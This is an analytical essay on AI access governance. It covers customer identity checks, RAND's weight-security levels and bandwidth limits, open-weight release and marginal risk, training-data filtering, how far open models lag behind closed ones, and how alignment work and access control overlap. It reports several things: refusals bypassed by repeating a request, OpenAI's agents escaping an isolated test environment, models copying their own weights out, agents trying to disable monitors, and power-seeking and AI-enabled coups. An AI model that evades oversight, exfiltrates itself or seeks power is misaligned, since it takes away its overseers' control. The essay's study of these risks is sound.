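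The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to broad know-your-customer (KYC) duties for AI. It says the case for them depends on several premises, including that some transactions are especially risky, that milder remedies won't work, that companies can tell which customers are dangerous, and that detection leads to useful enforcement. It argues that most of these premises don't hold for AI.

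Cato's privacy objection is mainly that descriptions of security projects and records of requests could show which companies have unpatched flaws. Collected from thousands of customers, this information would give a thief or a corrupt employee a list of targets that would not otherwise exist. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate misuse, and Cato fears that regulators would push for a period closer to the five years that apply to banks.

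Developers can partly address the concern about identity documents by having another company handle them. Anthropic's verification partner, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic looks at them only when it needs to, such as when deciding an appeal. For Anthropic's age checks, another company, Yoti, deletes the document and reports only a pass or a fail. The same method might work for nationality, but it wouldn't let a developer recognise a banned customer who returns under a new account name, because that requires someone to keep a record. Neither arrangement protects the records of requests, which are Cato's main worry. Keeping those records only briefly and strictly limiting who can read them would reduce that risk, but would also leave investigators with less evidence.

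The speech objection is that researchers and journalists will stop asking how attacks work if they think the government may read their questions. Some would move to foreign services or to models they can run themselves, where no US developer could see misuse. This is a strong argument against demanding a passport from everyone who asks about computer security, but a weaker one against checking the few people who want a model to carry out attacks. Cato accepts that checks may make sense when a developer gives a small set of partners early access. Tiers don't remove the concern completely, though, because developers also monitor the standard tier.

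Cato also imagines a tester working for a rural hospital system and a member of a ransomware gang who send a model the same request to map a network. No monitor could tell them apart by the words alone. Cato concludes that the checks will select for candour more than innocence, because honest customers will disclose everything while criminals lie. The example can equally be read as an argument for customer checks, since only information from outside the conversation could separate the two. A developer could ask the hospital whether it had hired the tester, but that takes time, so it is practical for a few thousand applicants and not for every user.

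Cato wants governments to test alternatives first: heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger security at the organisations criminals attack. Better security would help whichever model an attacker used. Penalties are less promising against state-backed hackers, and Cato itself notes that American subpoenas have little force abroad.

Its evidence on benefits comes from banking. In one year, US bank-reporting rules cost $59 billion to comply with and produced 28 million reports, but led to only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, or about one for every 100,000 reports. These figures understate the rules' benefit because they leave out other agencies' investigations and any crimes the rules deterred. They are still a good reason to be cautious about collecting reports on everyone. The bank rules apply to every large cash transaction, however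 well the bank knows the customer, so they resemble the check on a million accounts far more than the check on applicants.

For AI, nobody can yet make even this rough comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their customer checks in detail but report no measured effect on misuse. The figures they publish are for other safeguards, and show, for example, how often a model refuses a harmful request or a classifier blocks a known trick. Customer checks therefore provide no direct support so far for premise 5 in the argument for shifting effort, that access work prevents more harm for the same effort.

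Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. A developer could hire testers to apply for restricted access with false identities and invented employers, then count how many it approved. This would replace the 90% in the illustrative example with a measured figure. The effect on misuse is harder to measure, because a hacker whom OpenAI turns away may go to another developer, and OpenAI would see only that its check had worked.

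## Weight security and open release

Customer checks work only while the developer runs the model. Someone who has the weights can run it on a private machine, where the developer can't verify their identity, read their requests or close their account. Outsiders can get the weights if somebody steals them or the developer publishes them. A thief may keep a stolen copy secret, whereas anyone can download an *open-weight model*, but the developer can't recall the copies in either case.

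Refusal training offers little protection once someone else has the model's weights. The refusals are part of those weights, so the new holder can train the model further on examples in which it complies, until it stops refusing. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2026, describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone with the weights. AISI's testers didn't need to reverse it in DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. When the model occasionally refused a hacking exercise, they got past the refusal by repeating the request a few times.

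Model weights are an attractive target because a thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model (RAND, 2024). Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less for about 750 words. RAND also counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked.

### Five levels of protection against theft

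RAND interviewed 32 experts, most of them from AI companies, the security industry and national security agencies, and listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights. These include guessing passwords, bribing staff and a military takeover of the building. Some need only cheap equipment, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another, so RAND defined five security levels, each by the type of attacker a system at that level should stop.

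| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying; two independent layers of security |
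| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

SL1 and SL2 mostly require ordinary good security practice, applied everywhere. SL3 is harder because an insider already has a pass and a password, so the developer has to limit how many people can reach the weights and what they can do with them. At SL4, the attacker may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found, so RAND advises developers to build the most critical protections into hardware instead of relying on software.

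The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Public evidence can't easily settle this, because many of the national security experts said most such attacks they knew of had never become public.

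### What developers have and what SL5 would take

Developers seldom say which level they have reached. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had put more than 100 security controls in place for its newest models, mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, roughly the kind SL3 is meant to stop. In *Security*, a talk from the same month, a leader of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The task force is a non-profit that works with AI developers on security, but the speaker said nobody states their level publicly, so the estimate is an informed guess. It is also more than a year old.

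Later assessments are not much more encouraging. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research, and found that the field had yet to adopt systematic security practices. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that data centres now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and that security costs less when builders include it from the start. Some of Gekker's co-authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers. They disclose this, and the experts they consulted chose and ranked the priorities, but the affiliation may still have influenced the report.

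In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible with the technology then available. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) has since set out draft requirements for the Task Force. They are meant to protect against an attacker with resources comparable to 1,000 specialists working for years and a budget of up to $1 billion. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

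The six months are realistic only if developers prepare years ahead. New buildings take a long time, as do security features inside AI chips, which a developer has to request from the chip maker while the chip is still being designed. Under the draft, the network for protected work has no outside connection. It contains *weight enclaves*, isolated groups of machines that hold the most capable models and run only code that the developer has tested and signed. Staff work without wireless devices, in rooms built to the standards governments use for intelligence secrets.

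The total burden on developers is hard to estimate. They must keep each enclave in one building and use encrypted disks for large transfers between enclaves, which could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a developer might carry updates between sites once a day, but they call this speculative.

An isolated network also can't serve customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they are mainly considering a developer close to automating its own AI research, which would gain more from using the model internally than from selling access to it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents SL5 as more achievable for running a finished model. It describes facilities that could be built today with proven technology, including one-way data links. But their limited connections and fixed software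 make them suitable mainly for national security and emergency response, so a developer with millions of customers still can't have SL5 and keep its ordinary business.

Companies are therefore unlikely to pay for SL5 unaided, particularly as much of the harm from a theft would fall on others. Gekker and colleagues call for public investment in measures that no single company can justify commercially, and for governments to share classified warnings with developers. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the US standards agency NIST has drafted an analysis of threats to AI data centres and some basic recommendations. This guidance is a start, but it doesn't fund the construction of secure facilities.

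### Limiting how fast data can leave

One SL5 measure is simple enough to work through in numbers. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while its written answers are tiny. A developer can therefore install hardware that limits how much data leaves the enclave each second. If the weights have size *S*, the limit is *B*, and an attacker can use a share *f* of the outgoing traffic without anyone noticing, the theft takes

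*t* = *S* / (*fB*)

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and outbound traffic is limited to 1 megabyte per second. An attacker who controlled the whole connection would need about 23 days to copy them. An attacker who could use only 1% of the connection without being detected would need more than six years, by which time the model would be worthless. The limit protects smaller models less, because an attacker using the whole connection could copy a 50-gigabyte model in 14 hours.

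RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and hardly noticeable to legitimate users, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. How disruptive it is seems to depend on the use. One megabyte per second carries about 250,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model produces) each second, which is plenty for many research teams but too little for a product with millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave.

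The limit on outgoing data works the same way whether a spy or the model itself is sending it. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, and expect the defences against it to overlap substantially with those against states. The isolated network and the signed-code rule should hinder both. However, background checks on staff don't protect against a model, and the draft contains no measures designed specifically for a misaligned model.

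Even an isolated environment needs to be tested against the model running in it, since OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from an environment that was meant to be cut off. Experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked research on AI systems that attack the machines hosting them among the ten most cost-effective priorities in security. Part of the spending on weight security is therefore useful even if planning is not separable, which is unusual among access measures.

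### Degrees of openness and marginal risk

Developers have many choices between secrecy and full release. They can keep a model for internal use, give it to a few partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or host it for anyone to use. A hosted service may let customers train their own version without seeing the weights. A developer can also publish the weights, sometimes with a licence that forbids certain uses, and the most open developers publish the training data and code as well.

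Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off and on again, but no developer can do that to copies other people have downloaded. A licence lets the developer sue a company that breaks its terms, but it won't deter a criminal gang.

Whether a release is too dangerous depends partly on what people can already get. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues for measuring *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds beyond that of existing technology. An open model that explains how to write a phishing email adds very little if search engines and other models already do so. The assessment should also consider existing defences, such as spam filters, and how easily people could strengthen them.

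OpenAI applied a version of this test before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. To imitate a malicious user, its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model was still weaker than OpenAI's hosted model o3, and only slightly more capable in biology than other open models. The released model's general ability wasn't new either, judging by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one score. gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, while two earlier Chinese open models, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and one of Qwen3, score 142.2 and 145.8. These differences are within the margin of error, but they support the view that this release added little.

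The test has a serious weakness when developers apply it one release at a time. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release passes, but the total increase after ten releases may be large. The least cautious developer also sets the baseline for all the others. Assessors could partly correct for this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what a person could do with a search engine in 2023.

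### Making published weights harder to misuse

Developers could publish weights more safely if retraining couldn't easily restore dangerous abilities. Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place, so a promising alternative is to keep dangerous knowledge out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing documents about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, then trying to teach the finished models the missing material.

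The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. They did more than ten times better than existing methods that developers apply after the main training. Filtering caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities and added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

This is a big improvement on refusals, but a determined attacker could do more training. By a rough calculation, training a model of that size on 300 million tokens would take less than a day on one high-end AI chip. Finding that much good text on the subject would be harder, though less of an obstacle for a state laboratory than for an amateur. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

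Filtering is likely to suit some dangers better than others. A model can be a good chemistry tutor without detailed knowledge of how to enhance a virus. Hacking knowledge is harder to separate because programmers need much of it to fix the same flaws that criminals exploit. A model trained without that material might be a poor programmer. Filtering also protects the public only if every developer of a capable open model uses it.

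### How long closure protects

If other developers publish a comparable model later, keeping one model closed only delays the danger. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

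Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, is an example of this lag. It scores 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 of Google DeepMind's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier, on 18 November 2025. The margins of error on the two scores overlap heavily, so it is better to rely on the average than on any single pair.

AISI tested models' hacking ability on 70 short exercises, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks, including one with a 32-step attack that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the exercises as closed models from four months earlier, while DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind closed models. On the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

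CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still well behind the strongest closed US models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag for its successor, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months.

| What the test measured | Period | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | About 3 months |
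| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures show no clear trend, but they all fall between three and ten months. All of them share a weakness, because such comparisons run models in simple set-ups, whereas developers train them to work inside more elaborate coding software, as the newsletter Interconnects points out. AISI's simulated networks also had no defenders, so these results don't show that any of the models could break into a well-guarded company.

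Past lags may also be a poor guide to the next one. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that its results don't predict when open models will match them. Adding a lag of four to seven months to April gives August to November 2026 for open models to catch up, but the early end of that range looks too soon. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot planned to publish at the end of July, outperformed GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin in a joint test by AISI and CAISI. The Decoder also reported that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

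### What the delay is worth

A delay of several months prevents harm only if somebody uses it to prepare. Take the port whose engineer wanted to test its cargo-booking site. Suppose a new closed model can find and exploit a class of flaws in the port's software, and that the port and its suppliers need *d* months to remove them. If they start in month *s* and a comparable open model appears in month *L*, the port is exposed for

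max(0, *s* + *d* − *L*)

months. With *d* set at ten months, the results are as follows.

| | Developer publishes the weights at once | Open equivalent after 4 months | Open equivalent after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port starts work at once | 10 months exposed | 6 months exposed | 3 months exposed |
| Port waits for the open model | 10 months exposed | 10 months exposed | 10 months exposed |

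If the port waits for the open model's release before starting repairs, closure postpones its exposure without shortening it. If it starts immediately, each extra month of closure removes a month of exposure, with none left once the repairs can be finished before the release. To start immediately, the port needs to know about the flaws, which may require access to the closed model. A developer that keeps a dangerous model entirely to itself therefore wastes some of the delay. Tiered access for vetted defenders is a way to avoid this.

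The calculation covers only attackers who have to wait for an open model. State hackers might steal the closed model, or gain access to an account through deception as they did with Claude in 2025. Keeping models closed is much less useful without weight security, because a state that could steal every new model would never have to wait.

Security fixes can also help attackers, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. Organisations remain exposed until they install the update, and many take weeks or months to do so.

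When the delay ends, the capability may also be much cheaper. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5 on exercises that both models solved every time. At advertised prices, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per exercise and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. A gang that couldn't afford to attack a thousand small firms with the closed model might well be able to afford it with the open one.

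### What people gain from open weights

Open release also has considerable benefits. AISI warns about its dangers but notes that users can run an open model privately without sending data back to a developer, adapt it to their own tasks and rely on it not to change. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also needs the weights. Researchers who look inside a model for goals of its own shouldn't have to depend entirely on the company that developed it.

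Open weights also protect users from losing access. The foreign businesses that lost Fable 5 would have kept a model they had downloaded. Countries share this interest because otherwise a few companies and the government with authority over them decide who may use the most capable systems.

The benefit to defenders is more disputed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both points seem fair. A technology company with a skilled security team can do a great deal with an open model, but a hospital without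 such a team may face the new attacks without getting the benefit.

### Stopping the spread or adapting to it

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is the best-known case for restricting access to dangerous AI. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They compare the most dangerous AI capabilities to the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which governments have kept from terrorists fairly successfully. Under their nonproliferation policy, governments would track advanced AI chips, developers would protect model weights from theft, and technical safeguards would stop users from getting help with dangerous tasks.

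Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, opposes trying to prevent misuse by limiting who can obtain AI capabilities in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argues that once one developer reaches a capability, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly, so more and more people can obtain it. To stop them all, a government would need increasingly intrusive control over ordinary computers and research. She calls the period before a capability spreads an *adaptation buffer*, and thinks governments should use it to prepare, for instance by strengthening cyber defences and protection against disease.

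The evidence on costs supports Toner's view. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched models that had led the field a year or less before. Unlike enriched uranium, a model of a given capability gets easier to make every few months and can be copied over the internet. Tracking the chips in large data centres may slow the first reproduction of a capability, but it can do little about a model that runs on a gaming computer.

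Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have the better argument where society can't adapt quickly. A software company can repair a flaw in weeks, and the lag of four to seven months might be enough for many of its customers to install the fix. Preparing for an engineered pandemic means improving ventilation, stockpiling protective equipment and building vaccine manufacturing capacity, all of which take years. If an open model ever gave amateurs the ability to start a pandemic, a few months' warning would hardly help, and a single release could do unacceptable harm.

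The two policies also support each other to some extent. Weight security and cautious release lengthen the period Toner wants to use to prepare, and her preparations make its end less disastrous. The policies compete mainly for money and political attention, and they differ over how much intrusion is justified to gain another month. A reasonable division would rely on adaptation for most cybercrime and reserve strict release limits for capabilities, especially in biology, that could kill very large numbers of people before defences were ready.

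Such limits would have to bind developers in more than one country. The top open-weight models in Epoch AI's and AISI's comparisons come from Chinese companies, and a US developer that keeps its own model closed has no say over when those companies publish theirs. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' hacking abilities also doesn't yet cover open-weight models, The Next Web reports. Without an agreement that includes China, even the strictest US policy would let Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek decide the length of the delay.

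## Where alignment work and access control depend on each other

Alignment work and access control compete for staff and money, but some measures reduce both kinds of risk, and some of the most important safeguards in one work only if the other is in place. People who argue for moving effort from alignment to access usually treat the two as rivals.

Ngo (2024) went further in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk he called a provocation, and proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argued that AI systems are changing from tools into agents, and that a person misuses an agent by telling it to do something harmful on its own. From then on, the agent behaves much as it would if it had decided to do the harm itself, so the two cases differ mainly in "the very first bit".

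Suppose the port has an AI agent run its cargo-booking site, and the agent copies the customer records to an outside server. A bribed clerk may have ordered the transfer, or the agent may have chosen it as a shortcut while doing another job. The same queries and large transfer would appear in the logs either way, and a program that blocks unusual transfers would stop the copying in both cases.

Ngo found similar overlaps in other technical work. Someone might plant a *backdoor* in a model, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour when a certain input arrives. A model might also behave well until it detects a chance to pursue something else. To find either, researchers have to look for inputs that radically change what the model does. Ngo also compared jailbreaks, in which a person words a request to get around a model's safeguards, with hidden messages between AI systems. Both involve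 an input that leads a model to do something bad, sent by a person in the first case and by an AI system in the second.

Some of developers' safety work already serves both alignment and access control. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI tests its monitoring systems on incidents in which AI agents try to evade or disable them. A monitor that passes should also be harder for a human intruder to switch off. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* describes a joint exercise, announced in August 2025, in which the two companies tested each other's public models for self-preservation and for support of human misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at giving the right instructions priority but did less well against jailbreaks. One exercise can therefore cover both risks,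 but a good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

### Coalitions of people and AI systems

Ngo suggested replacing the categories of misuse and misalignment with the *misaligned coalition*, a group of people and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately. Examples include terrorist groups and law-breaking companies. He thinks defenders can usually respond the same way whether the people or the AI systems are in charge, even if nobody knows which. The idea also suits some cases that involve both misuse and misalignment, such as a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to smuggle out its weights.

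Ngo considered the size of the coalition more important than who leads it. He thought military programmes were probably behind most of the worst biological weapons, though people often discuss such weapons as something terrorists might build with an open model. A state will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes the weights, so someone who worries mainly about states might want more open release, to help defenders. Access rules aimed at small groups reduce the danger of spreading AI widely but can increase the danger of concentrating it.

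*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) treats catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power as separate families of scenario, though it allows that they can occur together. The distinction helps in choosing a fix. The port can dismiss a clerk who ordered the transfer and keep using the model. But if the agent chose the transfer itself, dismissing the clerk won't help, and other customers' agents may do the same because they run on the same model.

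*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide to safety reports, calls for developers to provide evidence about means, motive and opportunity, both for AI systems that might misbehave and for staff who might. This makes it a good test of how far alignment work and access control overlap.

| | Evidence about the AI system | Evidence about staff |
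|---|---|---|
| Means | Tests of hacking, persuasion and hidden reasoning | How much more the model helps than public ones do; how well it resists jailbreaks |
| Motive | Tests that offer an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved; study of the model's internal workings | Security vetting; records of past violations |
| Opportunity | The system's permissions; monitoring; security tests | Who has access; monitoring; defences against deception |

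Tests of hacking ability and good monitoring help against both threats. The two kinds of evidence about motive barely overlap, because we can't learn a model's aims by vetting a clerk, or the clerk's by examining the model. Passport checks also help against only one of the threats, and would not have helped the water company whose planner exploited a badly worded goal.

Delaney and colleagues expect that as models improve, it will become harder to argue that a model lacks the means to do harm. They also think controls alone are a fragile defence against a powerful misaligned model, so evidence about motive will probably matter most in the long run. That limits Ngo's proposal. Much of the work on monitoring and jailbreaks now serves both alignment and access control, but the part that can't serve both is likely to become more important.

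### How alignment can help the wrong people

Ngo saw mostly overlap, but *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025, in *Philosophical Studies*) argues that there is a conflict. The paper uses "AGI" to mean AI agents that do every kind of intellectual work much better than people. A misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, while an aligned one would do what some group of people wanted, and that group might use it to dominate everyone else.

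The definition of alignment doesn't make this second outcome inevitable, because much depends on the *alignment target*, the group whose goals the system is supposed to share. An AGI aligned with one company could harm anyone outside it, but one aligned with every being whose interests count morally would exclude nobody. But people can use the same methods to realign a system later, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look at the techniques developers actually use.

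In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Developers use this to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty also make a model a better source of dangerous instructions. Training for harmlessness counteracts this, but users often find ways round it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model with little training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous, even without training in harmlessness.

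A second technique, *representation engineering*, alters patterns in a model's internal activity while it runs. Researchers can use it to make a model more honest or less inclined to seek power, but a malicious designer could use it to do the reverse. The developers of constitutional AI, a technique in which feedback comes from a model instead of people, acknowledged a similar problem, writing that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

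How much danger this adds depends on what access people have to the model. Anyone who can send it a request can try a jailbreak. Retraining it with feedback requires at least a service that lets customers train their own version. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internals, which only the developer's staff and anyone who steals the model have if it is closed. Weight security and release limits can therefore reduce the misuse that alignment research makes possible. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) uses the term "bad principal problem" for the underlying risk that malicious people get powerful AI that is aligned to them. Its remedies include blocking their access to large computing clusters and limiting open release of the most powerful models.

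The conflict doesn't extend to all alignment work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think research on *robustness*, which keeps a model's behaviour stable when inputs are unfamiliar or hostile, doesn't lead to misuse as directly. They describe their conclusion as necessarily speculative because it rests on a few current techniques. The general point still seems sound, since an AI system that ignores its instructions is of little use in carrying out a long criminal plan.

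### Less agency, less resistance

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung identify another trade-off that bears on separability. An AGI that consistently pursued its own goals over a long period, including the goal of resisting misuse, would probably succeed in resisting it, because it would be much more capable than the people trying to misuse it. An AGI with little agency would be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal, but it couldn't deliberately resist anyone, so a malicious user would only need to get past its training.

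A separable planner is close to this second kind of system. If separability holds, the planner's own goals pose less danger, but they may also provide less protection. People would have to supply that protection from outside, which is a good argument for access governance.

The argument has limits. A planner without lasting goals can still follow rules about what to refuse, but such rules are easier to get around than a concern for consequences. The 2025 hackers split their operation into tasks that looked innocent, and a system that cared about the consequences of its work might have been more likely to notice. The trade-off is also specific to AGI. With weaker systems, more agency can make misuse worse, because someone who hijacks an agent gets a system that can act unaided.

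The other support for a shift comes from what Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call *uniform improvements*, which reduce one risk without raising the other. They suggest several candidates:

- reducing competitive races between developers;
- mandatory risk assessments by outsiders before release;
- clear liability for harm;
- *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use;
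- know-your-customer rules.

They conclude there is a "defeasible but substantive reason" to give such measures more weight than narrow technical ones. More money for alignment research could make misuse easier.

This supports social and legal measures in general better than it supports customer checks on hosted models. The know-your-customer scheme that the paper cites, by Egan and Heim, applies to computing providers. It could bring a reckless developer to a government's attention and so reduce misalignment risk. Checking the identities of a chatbot's customers does not have that effect. A convincing safety case also needs evidence about the model's goals, which alignment researchers have to produce.

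Some access policies could increase the danger from misalignment. *The cruel trade-off between AI misuse and AI x-risk concerns* describes an AI company that considers itself responsible and fears misuse most. Such a company has a reason to release little and race internally towards an AGI powerful enough for defence, but racing is one of the worst policies for someone who fears accidents and thinks alignment is hard. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a similar trade-off in limits on open weights, which prevent some misuse but also hinder independent safety research and concentrate power.

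### Why misaligned AGI remains a catastrophic risk

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think these points make alignment unnecessary. They assume that AGI will pursue goals, and defend this assumption by citing the strong incentives to build agents instead of tools. Their paper therefore provides no evidence on whether planning is separable, but it explains what would be at stake if it weren't.

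They answer two objections to the claim that a misaligned AGI would seek power. The first is that seizing power takes a lot of effort, and a system would usually reach its goal sooner by specialised means. They reply that a sufficiently superior system might be able to take power with little effort. It could also seek power while pursuing its goal directly, just as people who drink water to stay alive also look after their health in other ways.

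The second objection is that an AGI might act on many habits, each suited to a particular situation, rather than maximise a single goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that such a system could probably still plan, and would then recognise that power is useful. They add that even without planning, training would select useful habits, and grabbing power is useful in many situations.

Their last argument doesn't depend on either reply. If superintelligent aliens were about to reach Earth and nobody knew what they wanted, people would be right to worry, even if every theory about the aliens' motives was flawed. This is persuasive about systems that have goals, but it doesn't show that a planner will acquire goals.

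The paper calls the case for power-seeking credible but not yet established, and accepts that systems with limited goals or habits tied to particular situations may be safer. It also says that alignment techniques may be worth using even if they always increase the risk of misuse, depending on how much they reduce the risk of takeover. It therefore supports putting more effort into governance, but not postponing alignment work until access is secure.

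### Models in use inside the developer

Access governance has a large gap before a model reaches any customer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Customer checks and release controls do not apply at this stage, because the developer is the user and already has the weights. Weight security may keep thieves out, but many of the people who could misuse the model are inside the organisation.

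Developers often use their best models internally for weeks or months before release. According to Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before releasing it. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Staff may also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of public models. The attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 also began in the companies' own tests, where checks on customers would have made no difference.

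An internal model can also do kinds of damage that a customer's copy usually can't, because it may have access to training systems, security controls and the weights. Delaney and colleagues warn that a malicious employee or a misbehaving model could corrupt the data for the next model, so that the damage grows with each generation. Either could copy the weights to an outside system, and an employee could use the model to develop a weapon or attack other computers.

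Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that greatly speed up AI research, because competitors would benefit too. Strict limits on customer access could add to this reluctance by making release less profitable. Companies would then keep their strongest systems in-house for longer, where few outsiders can examine them.

Governments have begun to address developers' internal use of frontier models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from this use. The European Union's code of practice asks signatories to protect against insider threats, including models that copy themselves to outside systems. But Delaney and colleagues point out that the two state laws set no minimum standard for a developer's plan, so a weak plan may comply. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers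 produce a full new report within 14 days if something seriously undermines the previous safety case. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) also calls for more disclosure, partly because insiders could misuse these models without outside oversight. Disclosure would help outsiders notice a problem, but someone would still need the authority to stop it.

### Power for those who keep access

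Even perfect access control would leave somebody with access. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take up a 2023 argument by Simon Friederich. A fully aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want, so operators with a near-monopoly on it could have far more power than any present technology gives. A government could reserve such a system for elected leaders and write rules for its use. But if a leader ignored the rules, the system would not resist, and other people might be too weak to enforce them.

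Separability increases the risk that the people in charge of an AI system will misuse it. The case for access governance assumes that a planner without aims of its own serves whoever directs it, including the head of the company that built it. Screening out criminals would not stop a chief executive or a president from misusing the planner.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could use AI to seize power. One reason, according to *Extreme power concentration*, is that AI progressively removes the need for human workers. A would-be dictator now needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems did their jobs, that obstacle would largely disappear. That post says far too few people work on the problem and names only three groups that do most of the work, including its author's own.

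A commenter in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* connected this danger to misalignment. People who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with the job, and couldn't easily have other people watch over it. If the AI had aims of its own, it could take the power for itself. Nobody has tested this, but the mechanism is plausible, so a failure to restrain powerful users could also lead to a loss of control to AI. If the planner had no aims, only the human danger would remain, though it would still be serious.

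### Restraining the people in charge

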